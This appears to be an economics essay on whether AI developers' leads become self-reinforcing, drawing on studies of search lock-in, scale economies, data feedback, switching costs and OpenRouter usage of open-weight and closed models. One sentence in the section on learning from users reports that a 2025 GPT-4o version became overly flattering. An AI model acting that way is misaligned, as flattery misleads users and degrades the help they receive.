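*Increasing Returns*, the Santa Fe Institute's summary of Arthur's theory, cites social networking, where Facebook beat Myspace, and search, where Google beat Yahoo and AltaVista, as markets in which a firm that gets ahead can lock in its position. But Facebook and Google both started later and had to overtake larger rivals. Increasing returns cannot explain how they did that, but may explain why they then kept their leads.

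### Why people stay with Google

A decades-long lead like Google's in web search could reflect quality, the effort of switching, ignorance of the alternatives or inattention. To separate these explanations, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2025) recruited American desktop users for *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* and varied the conditions under which they chose a search engine.

In one experiment, researchers required some Google users to choose between search engines. This raised Bing's market share by only 1.1 percentage points. Many more users should have left if they had stayed with Google only because changing the settings was a nuisance, so the effort of switching explains very little of why people stay.

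The researchers paid other Google users to try Bing for two weeks. Those who accepted came to think better of it, and 33% preferred to keep using it after the payments ended. Many of them had therefore been avoiding a product they liked once they knew it. The proportion would probably be lower among all Google users, because these people were willing to try Bing.

For another group, the researchers changed the default search engine from Google to Bing. Many participants did not change it back, although they were free to and it took little effort. They cannot all have preferred Bing, since hardly anyone chose it when asked. The researchers attribute the failure to switch back to persistent inattention.

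Allcott and colleagues then fitted a model of demand to these results. They estimate that if users had accurate beliefs about Bing's quality and faced no obstacles to choosing it, Bing would gain about 15 percentage points of market share and the average user would be better off by $6 a year. Google would still have a large majority. Most of its lead on desktop computers therefore reflects a real preference for its results, but a substantial part reflects unfamiliarity and inattention.

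The finding that people like Bing more after trying it is consistent with van de Rijt's conclusion that inferior winners survive mainly because nobody tries the alternatives. It also shows why a menu of options may not help, since people who have never used a product tend to pick the name they know. But the experiment took Google's quality as given, and Google may owe some of that quality to data from its many users. If so, a preference for Google today could partly result from an earlier lead.

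### When early luck lasts

Every time a user has an occasion to choose again, the leader keeps that user if

benefit of its larger following + switching cost > rival's advantage in quality

All three terms are as the user perceives them, so an untried rival's advantage has no effect on the user's choice. Early luck has a lasting effect only if this condition holds for most users year after year and luck is what gave the leader its following.

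How much a product gains over its rivals by having more users depends on whether those rivals can share the benefit. Email has a strong network effect, but it protects no provider because users of one service can write to users of every other. Compatible products compete mainly on quality and price. Multi-homing, where people join a new network without leaving the old one, also reduces the older network's advantage, though less than compatibility does, because the new network can grow until it is useful by itself.

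For lock-in to occur, the benefit of having more users also has to keep growing as a product gains them. If a product needs 10 million users to be as good as it can get, a firm with 100 million has no advantage from its users over a firm with 20 million, and several firms can survive. A market too small to support more than one product with 10 million users is more likely to stay with whichever came first.

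Switching costs, such as the time needed to learn a new keyboard layout, protect a leader even without a network effect. But they only help it keep the users it already has. In a fast-growing market, most future customers have not chosen yet, which is why Beta's two-year head start protected it so little.

To win customers from the leader, a rival needs an advantage that is large enough to notice and lasts long enough for people to act on it. In the markets that Tellis and colleagues studied, a better product took three to five years to become dominant. An advantage that the leader can copy within a few months gives the rival much less time, even if the rival pulls ahead again a few months later. Rapid improvement is therefore most dangerous to a leader that stays behind, or whose customers all have to replace what they use at about the same time.

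A technology that wins early on merit can stay dominant too long, just as one that wins by luck can. Arthur notes in his working paper that lock-in most often starts with a sensible decision. The narrow gauge of British railways, the programming language FORTRAN and the American system of colour television were all first chosen for sound engineering reasons. Conditions then changed, but by then users and equipment had adapted to the old choice. A well-informed observer could have predicted each early success from the technology's quality, and would have been wrong only in expecting that success to end when a better alternative appeared.

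## Which self-reinforcing advantages AI developers have

An AI developer's lead could reinforce itself in several ways. A large developer can spread the cost of research over more customers, learn from more users, attract more third-party tools, make it harder for customers to leave, place its assistant in software people already use, and use its best models to help build better ones. AI developers lack the QWERTY keyboard's kind of lock-in, though, because someone who leaves ChatGPT for Gemini can ask the same questions in the same words, while a typist who gave up QWERTY had to learn to type again.

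### Fixed costs and natural monopoly

A product has economies of scale when its average cost falls as a firm makes more of it. Training a frontier model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion, and each answer costs little by comparison. In 2025 OpenAI spent $34 billion and took in $13 billion in revenue, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. About $19 billion of that spending went on research and development, according to the Chinese financial news agency 财联社 (2026), in *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元*. To cover that $19 billion, a developer with 900 million users would need about $21 from each, while one with 90 million would need about $211.

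A market is a natural monopoly if one firm can serve all of it more cheaply than two or more firms could. If *C*(*Q*) is the cost of producing a quantity *Q*, the condition is

*C*(*Q*₁ + *Q*₂) < *C*(*Q*₁) + *C*(*Q*₂)

Any product with a fixed cost *F* and a constant cost per unit meets this condition, because splitting production between two firms means paying *F* twice.

*Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) concluded from this cost structure that the market for the most advanced models tends strongly towards concentration. GPT-4 was far ahead of every other model at the time. Fourteen months later, 16 developers had passed the original GPT-4 in Arena's ratings, and *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) described the competition as fierce. Korinek and Vipra still saw a growing force towards natural monopoly, but now said the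 outcome depended on whether costs or demand would grow faster.

A simple formula shows why. Suppose *N* equal firms share yearly revenue *R*, keep a fraction *m* of it after paying to run their models, and each spend *F* a year on research and training. A firm covers its costs only if *mR*/*N* is at least *F*, so the largest number of firms that can survive is

*N* = *mR* / *F*

If an industry has $100 billion in revenue and a 50% margin, and each firm spends $10 billion on research, five firms can survive. If research costs triple while revenue only doubles, three can. If both triple, five still can.

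Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier models had grown about 3.1-fold a year for 15 years. OpenAI's revenue grew 3.5-fold, from $3.7 billion in 2024 to $13.07 billion in 2025, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (2026). One year of revenue at one company is weak evidence, but it gives no sign that demand is growing more slowly than costs.

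The margin *m* may be the weaker point. If buyers see competing models as identical, each developer gains by undercutting the others until the price barely covers the cost of running the model, which leaves nothing for research. Narayanan and Kapur expect this to happen in the sale of tokens. They calculate that with a net margin of 5%, the industry would need $16 trillion to $32 trillion in annual revenue to recover its planned investment in five years. The upper figure is about a quarter of the world's annual economic output.

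The market could therefore still become concentrated later, even though developers now compete fiercely on price. Korinek and Vipra point out that many digital platforms lost money for years in the early 2000s, after which most firms gave up and one or a few survivors began to earn monopoly profits.

At least one developer, Anthropic, can already cover its own costs. Mowshowitz (2026), *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, which analyzes the prospectus for the company's share sale, reports positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year. The net loss of $80.7 billion in the headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, came from an accounting rule about notes whose value rose with the company's. Narayanan and Kapur would attribute much of the current margin to a shortage of computing capacity, which they expect to end.

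Scale also brings capital. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion of it, and had committed to buying roughly $800 billion of computing power. Shawn Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) puts its commitments at $441 billion. Researchers prefer to work where computing power is plentiful, so a newcomer has to pay them extra to move. A developer that succeeds early for any reason, including luck, can therefore raise money from confident investors and use it to build better models.

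### How cheaply followers catch up

Goldstein and Salib dispute almost all of this in a Minnesota Law Review essay, *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (2026). They accept that building the world's best model is enormously expensive, but argue that matching it six months later is cheap, so any monopoly would be short-lived. GPT-4 cost OpenAI more than $100 million to train. In late 2024 the Chinese developer DeepSeek trained V3, a much better model, for just over $5 million. That figure leaves out the research that made this possible, but Goldstein and Salib reply that now that the research exists, anyone can repeat the result for about the same price.

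They give two reasons why following the leading developers should stay cheap. Better methods halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. Performance also rises slowly with computing power, so a developer that accepts a slightly worse model needs far less of it. If a model's prediction error is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.05, a developer with a tenth of the computing power has an error only 12% higher.

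How much a follower saves depends on how far behind it is willing to be. Korinek and Vipra report that the computing power used to train frontier models had grown 4.1-fold a year. At that rate, matching last year's best model takes 24% of the computing power used for this year's, and better methods cut that to 9%. Based on the same two trends, a developer that wants to be only four months behind needs 44%. The best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months in 2026, so their developers must be spending heavily, unusually efficient, or learning from the leaders in ways that these trends don't capture.

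Goldstein and Salib also argue that training is cheap relative to the market. They compare perhaps $1 billion to train GPT-5 and $5 billion to run ChatGPT with revenue of more than $10 billion. Judging by OpenAI's accounts, their comparison seems to leave out most of the fixed cost. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development, more than its whole revenue for the year, because staying at the frontier means paying for staff, experiments and the next model as well as the last training run.

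Customers have also been slow to spend money on followers' models. Open-weight models accounted for 19% of the tokens that US businesses used in September 2026 but 4% of the spending. Low-priced followers limit what a leader can charge for older capabilities, but three developers still take nearly all the revenue.

The essay is more convincing about which firms lead. In 2017 Google had just invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and had more money and computing power than any start-up. OpenAI and Anthropic still overtook it. xAI, founded in March 2023, had a model in third place on Arena 17 months later. Their success shows that economies of scale can keep the number of leading firms small without determining which firms lead, but it doesn't show that entry is cheap, because all three newcomers had very rich backers.

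### Learning from users

In June 2023, seven months after ChatGPT's launch, Schrepel and Pentland predicted in *Competition Between AI Foundation Models* that user data would favour early leaders. More users would improve a model, a better model would attract more users, and random early events could lead to lasting dominance. They added that the ten-millionth user would improve the model much less than the first, so smaller rivals might eventually match the leader's quality without taking its customers.

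In *Data‐enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage*, Hagiu and Wright (2023) model competition between firms that learn from their customers. Learning is across users when one person's data improves the product for others, and within a user when it improves the product only for that person. A shorter article, *Is knowledge power?*, lists seven conditions that affect how well such learning protects a leader. The right-hand column applies them to AI models.

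| User data protects a leader if | How far AI models fit |
|---|---|
| it adds much to the product's value | Weakly, as most gains come from elsewhere |
| further data keeps helping | Weakly, as returns diminish |
| old data stays useful | Partly, as people bring harder tasks to newer models |
| rivals have no more to gain from new data | Unclear |
| rivals cannot copy the improvements | Partly, as anyone can study a model's answers but not its training |
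| rivals cannot get similar data elsewhere | Weakly for chat, better for records of work inside companies |
| one user's data helps other users | Partly, as a personal memory helps only its owner |

The second condition depends on how quickly the benefit levels off. Suppose a product with *n* million users gets *n* / (*n* + *k*) of the maximum possible benefit from their data. If *k* is 10, a leader with 100 million users gets 91% of that benefit and a rival with 20 million gets 67%. If *k* is 1, they get 99% and 95%, so the leader's extra 80 million users add only about 4 percentage points. Hagiu and Wright point out that an entrant with a better learning method can even overtake a firm with more data, because it learns more from each new customer and can afford to charge less to win them.

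Goldstein and Salib argue that changes in training have made user data nearly irrelevant. Until late 2024, developers improved their models mainly by training them to predict more human text. They now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem with a checkable answer, such as a math problem. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make the reasoning behind successful attempts more likely. The scarce inputs are good problems and virtual environments in which software can check the results, and engineers can build both without any customers. Too much attention to users' reactions can also make a model worse. In 2025, it helped make one version of GPT-4o so flattering that it became less useful.

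This is persuasive for mathematics and code, but agents also do work that no simple test can check. Records of how they handled a company's real tasks, and where people corrected them, would help developers train agents for such work. Narayanan and Kapur report that companies have so far been unwilling to let developers train on these records, but warn that one willing customer in each industry might be enough to start the cycle. A developer that sells many agents has more chances to find such a customer.

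The need to handle rare cases could make such records more valuable than the formula suggests. Hagiu and Wright give the example of driver-assistance systems, which reach 90% accuracy with a moderate amount of driving data but need far more to gain the last few points. Those last points are worth the most because a system with 90% accuracy is not safe enough. Long office tasks are similar, because small differences in reliability compound over many steps. If user data removes the last errors, its value to a developer may keep rising past the point where it would have leveled off for a chatbot.

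*Layered Data Layered Power* (Radsch, 2026) argues more broadly against dismissing data. It holds that market power comes more from controlling how new data arises and who can use it than from owning a large stock, and its main example is Google's search monopoly. The comparison with Google search fits assistants that search the web better than it fits training a model to write code. No public experiment has measured how much better any leading model is because of its users, so the size of this advantage is still debated.

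### Plug-ins and shared tools

One person's use of ChatGPT improves it for others only through whatever the developer learns from that use. A stronger network effect could arise if outside programmers build useful tools for the most popular assistant first, because those tools would give people another reason to choose it, as software did for Windows.

OpenAI tried to start this cycle in November 2023 by letting anyone build custom versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, and then opening a store for them. Within a year, users had built more than a hundred thousand GPTs, and Korinek and Vipra thought ChatGPT might be turning into a platform. Narayanan and Kapur now call the store unsuccessful and consider Claude's plug-ins too thin to keep users from leaving.

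The cost of supporting a second assistant probably explains much of this. A tool maker serves a smaller platform whenever the extra sales exceed the cost of adapting the tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI models to data and software, lowers that cost because a company that makes its calendar or database available through MCP can offer it to several assistants at once. Every provider then benefits from the network, as with email, so it doesn't protect any particular provider from competition.

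The standard does not make assistants fully interchangeable. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes that each provider still has its own way of choosing models, logging users in and presenting tools. For now, though, network effects among outside developers look like the weakest of the possible advantages, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both tried and failed to create strong ones.

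### What a customer loses by leaving

Switching from one bare model to another is easy. Routing software can send the same request to any of several AI developers, so a programmer may need to change only a setting. But engineers often tune their prompts, the written instructions they give a model, to the quirks of one model. AI developers also use different formats for letting a model call other software, and someone has to translate between them (He et al.).

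Narayanan and Kapur argue that developers have a strong motive to raise these costs. If competition leaves no profit in selling tokens, developers have to earn it from the products they build on top, which customers can become attached to. An assistant accumulates past conversations, company documents and tests of what counts as good work, and it becomes part of people's routines. A customer may be able to replace the model but not everything built up around it. The case that worries them most is an AI agent that works with every team in a company, such as Claude Tag, which Anthropic launched in June 2026. It could come to hold so much unwritten knowledge about how the company runs that the company could not do without it.

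Staff habits also help a developer keep its customers. People who learn to direct one company's agents gain skills that only partly transfer to another's, and they may lose the ability to do the work themselves. Some become attached to a particular model. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, users protested until the company brought it back. And where buyers cannot judge the work even after it is done, a slightly better rival would find it hard to win them from a supplier they already trust.

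This kind of memory is what Hagiu and Wright call within-user learning. It helps developers keep customers but doesn't attract new ones, who have no history with any developer. Flat monthly subscriptions are a smaller obstacle to using a second service, because it costs the full fee however little a person uses it.

When AI developers keep overtaking one another, a supplier can hold customers with switching costs that would not protect it from a rival with a permanent advantage. Suppose a firm spends $50,000 a month on model access and would need $60,000 of engineers' time to switch. If a rival saved it 20%, or $10,000 a month, the firm would recover the cost of switching in six months, provided the saving lasted. But the median lead on Epoch AI's index lasts about seven weeks. An improvement worth $10,000 a month would bring in only about $16,000 in that time, so the firm should stay and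 wait for its own supplier to catch up. If switching cost only $5,000, the firm should switch every time.

Several things keep the barrier to switching AI suppliers low. Much of the information that would tie a company to its supplier sits in older business systems run by firms such as Salesforce and SAP, which don't want to hand it over. Before signing a contract, large buyers can insist on the right to take their data with them if they leave. Open standards such as MCP let them replace one agent without rebuilding its connections to everything else.

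He and colleagues still expect the balance to shift. They argue that as token prices fall, profits move to stored memory and to the interface through which people and agents work. MCP covers connections to tools, but customers may still find it hard to export what an assistant has learned. Evidence on how often customers switch is a better test of how hard it is to switch than either side's reasoning.

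### Defaults, bundles and cloud partners

Google and Microsoft have an advantage in distribution, meaning how a product reaches its users. Google can put Gemini into Android, Gmail and its office software, and Microsoft can put Copilot into Windows and Microsoft 365. A company that already pays for the office software then sees the assistant as nearly free and can add it when it renews its contract, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic have to win a separate sale.

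Defaults can also change which product people use without changing their opinion of it. In the search-engine experiments, many people kept Bing after researchers made it their default, although hardly anyone picked it from a menu of search engines. An assistant that opens at the press of a phone button could benefit from the same inattention.

Distribution has so far helped less than one might expect. Microsoft's and Meta's products reach billions of people, yet in Pew's survey far fewer US adults had used Copilot or Meta AI than ChatGPT. Microsoft does lead in workplace chat, where employers rather than users choose the software. Gemini's share of web visits has risen a great deal since early 2025, but its models also improved greatly in that period. Distribution probably helps most once an assistant is good enough that people see no reason to look for another.

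Cloud companies are both partners and rivals of the independent developers. Microsoft had put nearly $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024 and was then its only cloud provider. Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft could use that position to stifle OpenAI once it had its own competing models. Goldstein and Salib answer that no cloud company owns either OpenAI or Anthropic outright, and that Microsoft and OpenAI have clashed as often as they have cooperated.

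Model developers now have similar power over the applications that buy from them. Anthropic sells models to Cursor and competes with it, for instance. Besanson (2026), in *The Inference Bottleneck*, works out when such a seller would gain by treating its customers worse than its own product. The quality of an application *i* is

*Q*ᵢ = *α* × *q*ᵢ + (1 − *α*) × *e*ᵢ

where *q*ᵢ is the quality of service it gets from the model's developer, *e*ᵢ is the application maker's own effort, and *α* is the weight of the first. By giving a rival slower answers or fewer features, the developer lowers *q*ᵢ and attracts some of the rival's users. It also loses the revenue from tokens that those users would have consumed.

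In a simplified example, a developer earns $20 a month from each user of its own coding tool and $8 a month from the tokens it sells to a rival tool for each of the rival's users. If the developer sabotages the rival's service and 100 users leave, it loses $800 a month, so it gains only if more than 40 of them move to its own tool. Few will move if the rival can easily switch to another developer's models, so the sabotage would lose money. Besanson finds that the incentive for sabotage is stronger when the developer's own application is more profitable and weaker when customers can leave.

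Besanson also models a developer that withholds its best model from most buyers. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 to everyone but gave only selected partners access to the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. Such a restriction can have a good safety reason and still give the partners a commercial advantage. None of this is evidence that any developer has deliberately harmed a customer. Besanson's model has one supplier, whereas real application makers can choose among at least three. Besanson presents the figures for each company as illustrations.

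### Models that help build their successors

The last advantage is that developers use their own models to write code and run experiments, so a better model can speed up work on the next one. This has no close parallel in keyboards or video recorders. Google said in 2024 that AI already generated more than a quarter of its new code. Korinek and Vipra call this cycle an intelligence feedback loop. They argue that the leading developer could pull further ahead until nobody else could compete, if further progress does not become difficult too quickly.

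Their condition can be made more exact. Let *A* be the capability of a developer's best model, and suppose it grows at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *c* × *A*^*φ*

where *c* is a constant and *φ* is lower the faster new improvements become harder to find. If *φ* is above 1, the ratio between the leader's capability and the follower's keeps growing. If it is exactly 1, the ratio stays the same, and if it is below 1, the follower gradually closes the gap in proportion.

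In all three cases the follower stays equally far behind in time. If both developers improve according to the same rule, a follower three months behind will reach each level three months after the leader did. But the gap in index points grows if both speed up. At 12 points a year, a three-month lag is a gap of 3 points, and if self-improvement makes both developers four times as fast, the same lag is a gap of 12. Buyers who ignore a 3-point gap might respond to the larger one.

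A short lead grows only if the leader gains something that followers will not have when they reach the same stage, such as more computing power bought with the revenue from a better product. The leader might also keep its best model to itself and release a weaker one, leaving rivals less to learn from. Leads shrink when rivals copy the leader. Narayanan and Kapur note that the leading developers have adopted each major advance in training at almost the same time, and consider it highly implausible that one developer will suddenly and decisively pull ahead.

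By October 2026, using AI to improve AI had become an explicit business strategy. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic makes this "closing the loop" the core of its plan and warns in its prospectus that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Companies must list risks to investors in a prospectus, so the warning may be partly legal caution, but it still implies that Anthropic expects its competitors to attempt the same thing.

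Public results do not yet show one developer pulling far ahead. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within about two points of one another on Epoch AI's index that autumn, and the leading model kept changing. If AI help with research were already lengthening developers' leads, the gaps between them should have been widening. But the index covers only models that outsiders can test, so it would miss a much stronger model that a developer was using privately until that model was released.

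### Which advantages reward quality and which reward size

The six self-reinforcing advantages differ in whether they reward quality, which makes the better product win sooner, or size, which can protect a worse product. They also differ in whether they are getting stronger.

| Advantage | What it mainly rewards | Trend in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale economies | Revenue and access to capital | Costs rising fast, but so is demand |
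| Data feedback | Number of users, up to a point | Weak for chat, possibly growing for agents |
| Network effects | Number of users and outside tools | Weak, with open standards holding them down |
| Switching costs | Customers already won | Growing as agents take on more work |
| Distribution | Size in older markets | Growing as assistants move into office software and phones |
| Self-improvement | Quality of in-house models, and computing power | Growing, with no visible effect on leads so far |

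Self-improvement comes closest to rewarding quality alone, though even there a developer with a good model but little money could not run many experiments. Switching costs protect a developer equally well whether it won its customers on merit or by luck. They are growing while many companies are choosing an agent for the first time, so choices made in these few years may last longer than the choice of a chatbot did in 2023.

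These advantages also differ in how much they make the outcome depend on chance. Google and Microsoft had their distribution before ChatGPT launched, so it would be the same in every rerun of the market from November 2022 and would make the result easier to predict. Data feedback and switching costs can magnify small events after that date. They come closest to meeting Arthur's condition for lock-in, but only if their benefits do not level off first.

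A forecaster who relied only on the fixed advantages would have predicted badly. In 2022 Google had the money, chips, data, researchers and phones, but four years later it was second among consumers and received 9% of US businesses' spending on model access.

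## Whether the use of AI models follows their quality

Google's head start in money, chips and distribution did not make it the leader, so perhaps model quality decided the outcome. If so, customers should move to a better model soon after it comes out, and two models equal in quality and price should get similar use. Researchers have tested both predictions on records of which models people and firms use.

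The results are hard to interpret because popularity and quality usually rise together, and nobody can measure all of a model's quality. Suppose that a model's use depends on

*a* × measured quality − *b* × price + *c* × past popularity + unmeasured quality

With data on many models, a researcher can estimate *a*, *b* and *c*. But suppose one model writes code that is unusually easy to read, which no benchmark measures, and programmers liked it for that reason both last month and this month. The estimate of *c* will then be too high, because the calculation will attribute this month's popularity to last month's popularity instead of to readability. Music Lab solved this problem by having one group of listeners choose independently and by running the same market eight times, whereas the AI market has no such group and has run only once.

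Some situations come closer to an experiment. A newly released model has no users yet, so its own popularity cannot explain its first sales, although its developer's reputation might. When several companies run the same open-weight model at different prices, the model's quality can explain little of why customers choose one company over another. Comparing customers who can switch models in a minute with those who need months gives some idea of how much inertia matters.

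### Usage data from OpenRouter and Azure

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed study so far, combines records from two marketplaces. The first is OpenRouter, where customers can switch freely among hundreds of models and public pages show how many tokens each model processed per day in 2025. The second is Microsoft's cloud service Azure, whose records show what each client company used from July 2023 to June 2025. During that period, Azure did not yet offer Anthropic's models, and the only widely used models it offered were OpenAI's.

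OpenRouter's customers are mostly people who build apps, and start-ups are heavily overrepresented. Programming made up nearly half of the tokens in late 2025, and roleplay about 15%. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, estimate that the platform handled just under 1% of the market for running language models. People who like to try new models have more reason to join a marketplace that makes switching easy, so OpenRouter's data probably overstate how readily the average business switches. Neither source covers people who use ChatGPT or another assistant directly.

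### How quickly the leaders changed

No model stayed in first place on OpenRouter for more than a few months in 2025. The ten most used models of December 2025 processed about 60% of tokens that month, about 30% in September, and none in February, because their developers had not released them yet.

The leading developer changed too. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year, and Google's passed 40% by midyear. xAI then took the lead with Grok Code Fast 1, a cheap, fast coding model released in late August. Throughout the year, the largest developer had between 25% and 50% of tokens and the second largest had between 15% and 30%. As in the three-song example, someone could have predicted how concentrated the market would be without knowing who would lead it. A shorter version of the study for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis (2026), omits the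 Azure data and again reports frequent turnover among models and developers.

The timing of changes in the leading model is better evidence that customers were following quality than rapid turnover, which fashion could also cause. Among programmers, the lead passed from Claude 3.5 to Claude 3.7 and then to Claude 4 and 4.5, each time immediately after a release. Users were slower to take up new versions for easier tasks, such as trivia.

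Customers also often chose models that were less capable than the best one. On an index where the best model of December 2025 scored above 0.7, nine tenths of tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less. The average score of the models used was 0.51 for programming and 0.32 for translation. If use follows quality, then quality must mean how well a model does a particular task at a particular price.

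Some changes in token counts had little to do with quality or long-term price. Developers sometimes offer a model free for a few weeks to attract attention. Dataconomy reports that giveaways inflated the token count of MiniMax M2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, although it scored almost as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on a software engineering test (80.2% against 80.8%).

### Where a new model's users came from

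A release shows more about customers' choices when we can see which models lost users to the new one. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) examined three releases on OpenRouter in early 2025, and Demirer and colleagues later added others. They plotted the daily use of each new model and its main competitors for about three weeks before and after its release.

When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose. Use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash barely changed. Claude 4 Sonnet's users likewise came from Claude 3.7. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which was cheap and fast but not at the frontier, grew rapidly with no visible drop in the use of other models, so its growth seems to have come from new use.

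The Claude releases suggest how a developer can stay popular when each of its models lasts only a few months. On OpenRouter, Anthropic's customers moved to its next model almost as a group, even though they could have switched to a rival's model just as easily. They may have expected the new Claude to work with the software and prompts they had already adapted to the old one, or liked what Anthropic's models had in common.

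Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 72.9% on the Aider coding benchmark, compared with 60.4% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its reasoning mode, and cost $1.25 per million input tokens instead of $3. People adopted Gemini quickly, but in its first weeks they still used Claude 3.7 more, partly because Google at first limited how much anyone could use Gemini. After the full release, Gemini gained share gradually while the use of Claude 3.7 levelled off. Customers responded to the better and cheaper model over months, and Fradkin suggests that some programmers may have preferred Claude for qualities that benchmarks don't measure.

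These comparisons assume that nothing else happened at the same time. A large app that joined OpenRouter in the week of a release could produce the same pattern as thousands of individual decisions. Demirer and colleagues say the ideal study would give randomly chosen customers access to a new model and withhold it from the rest, but they had no way to run one.

### Cheaper models with equal scores

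Cheap open-weight models did not dominate OpenRouter in 2025, although they would have if customers cared only about benchmark scores and price. Using a regression on the prices of 152 models, Demirer and colleagues estimated that an open-weight model cost about 87% less than an equally capable closed one (a difference of about 2 in the natural logarithm of price).

Closed models kept most of the use even though open-weight models were almost 90% cheaper. Nagle and Yue found that between May and September 2025, open-weight models had 15% to 30% of OpenRouter's tokens, with an average of 21%, and only 4% of the revenue. Demirer and colleagues state in their introduction that the open-weight share stayed below 30%, but their weekly figures reach 45% in August before falling to 25% in December.

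Nagle and Yue estimated the cost of this preference for closed models. For each week from June to August 2025, they looked for closed models that had a cheaper open-weight rival with a better benchmark score. Qwen 235B, for example, beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 by 75% to 67% on a test of graduate-level science and by 52% to 46% on a coding test. It cost $0.18 per million tokens, compared with $2.00 for GPT-4.1, but GPT-4.1 was used far more. They then simulated moving all the tokens of each such closed model to a better and cheaper rival, and repeated this with four benchmarks and three rules for choosing the rival.

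Customers' bills fell by 57% to 80%, with a median of 71%, and the average benchmark score rose by 14%. Nagle and Yue then applied the median saving to the whole market, which they estimated at $35.1 billion for 2025, and calculated an unrealised saving of $24.8 billion a year.

That total is probably much too high. They extrapolated the market's size from Menlo Ventures' survey for the first half of 2025 by assuming exponential growth. Menlo's own estimate at the end of the year was $12.5 billion for API access to models, and a 71% saving on that would be about $8.8 billion. Customers could also have saved some of that without open-weight models, because newer closed models were sometimes both better and cheaper than the ones they were using.

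The saving measures the value of everything other than price and benchmark scores that affected customers' choices, so it doesn't show how much they lost through bad decisions. Nagle and Yue list possible reasons for these choices, including the work of adapting prompts to a new model, wanting a supplier they can hold responsible, fear of sending data to foreign companies, and the old belief that nobody loses a job for buying from the best-known firm. They could not separate these reasons from real differences in quality.

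Even a modest difference in reliability could justify the higher price of closed models. In the summer of 2025, closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens on average and open-weight models $0.23. Suppose a task takes a million tokens and each failure costs a programmer ten minutes, worth $10. The open-weight model saves $1.63 per task, so it is worth using only if it fails on at most 16 more tasks in a hundred than the closed model. If the task takes five million tokens and a failure costs the same, the open-weight model saves $8.15 and is worth using even if it fails on 80 more tasks in a hundred. Price therefore matters much more for agents, which use many tokens per task, than for a person asking occasional questions.

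A cleaner test compares companies that run the same open-weight model. Their prices varied widely, even though they all start from the same parameters and customers would seem to have little reason to pay more unless a company is faster or more reliable. Demirer and colleagues found that usage responded only moderately to price. When a company cut its price by 10%, the number of tokens it processed rose by about 12%. Part of that increase came from OpenRouter's own software, which favours low prices when it picks a company for customers who don't choose one.

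Some customers were probably paying for speed, reliable servers, or a company's promises about their data. Companies can also run slightly different versions of a model, for instance by storing its parameters less precisely, so small differences in quality may explain some choices. Habit and inattention probably explain others, even in a market where switching is very easy.

### How open-weight models overtook closed ones

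Open-weight models' share of OpenRouter's tokens rose from 40% in March 2026 to 60% by mid-June, according to *OSS models decisively overtook Proprietary models in market share* (2026), an analysis of the ten largest developers there. The investor Tunguz (2026), in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models*, puts it higher, at 69% at the start of June. In this table, the figures for January and August 2025 come from Demirer and colleagues, those for March and June 2026 from the analysis of the ten largest developers, and the other two from OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026*.

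| OpenRouter | Open-weight share of tokens |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | 25% |
| August 2025 | 45% |
| Early December 2025 | 31% |
| March 2026 | 40% |
| Mid-June 2026 | 60% |
| Late November 2026 | 78% |

The same thing happened on a similar marketplace run by the web-hosting company Vercel, where open-weight models processed 56% of tokens in August 2026 (Kitson, 2026, *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*). A month later, Menlo estimated their share among US businesses as a whole at only 19%. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) calls all the available measurements of open-model adoption "incredibly imprecise", so the exact shares matter less than the direction and speed of the change.

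The reversal makes some explanations of the 2025 puzzle less likely. If customers had avoided open-weight models mainly because they distrusted unfamiliar or Chinese suppliers, that distrust would probably not have disappeared in a few months. OpenRouter attributes the change to better models. In January and February only a few developers had models that could work well as agents, and open-weight developers caught up later in the year. Agents were also taking over most of the traffic, which made price more important. Use therefore seems to have followed quality and price once open-weight models were good enough for the fastest-growing work.

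But the reversal is weaker evidence that existing customers overcame their inertia. OpenRouter processed 5.4 trillion tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 250 trillion in the last full week of November 2026. Given the open-weight shares in the table, weekly use of closed models grew about 15-fold, from 3.7 to 55 trillion tokens, while that of open-weight models grew more than 100-fold. Much as when VHS overtook Betamax, most of the change could have come from new customers and new tasks, even if no existing customer left.

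Closed models' share of spending changed much less than their share of tokens. In November 2026 they still received nearly three quarters of the money spent on OpenRouter. If they had 22% of tokens and 74% of spending, their tokens cost on average about ten times as much as those from open-weight models. Customers were still willing to pay this premium for part of their work.

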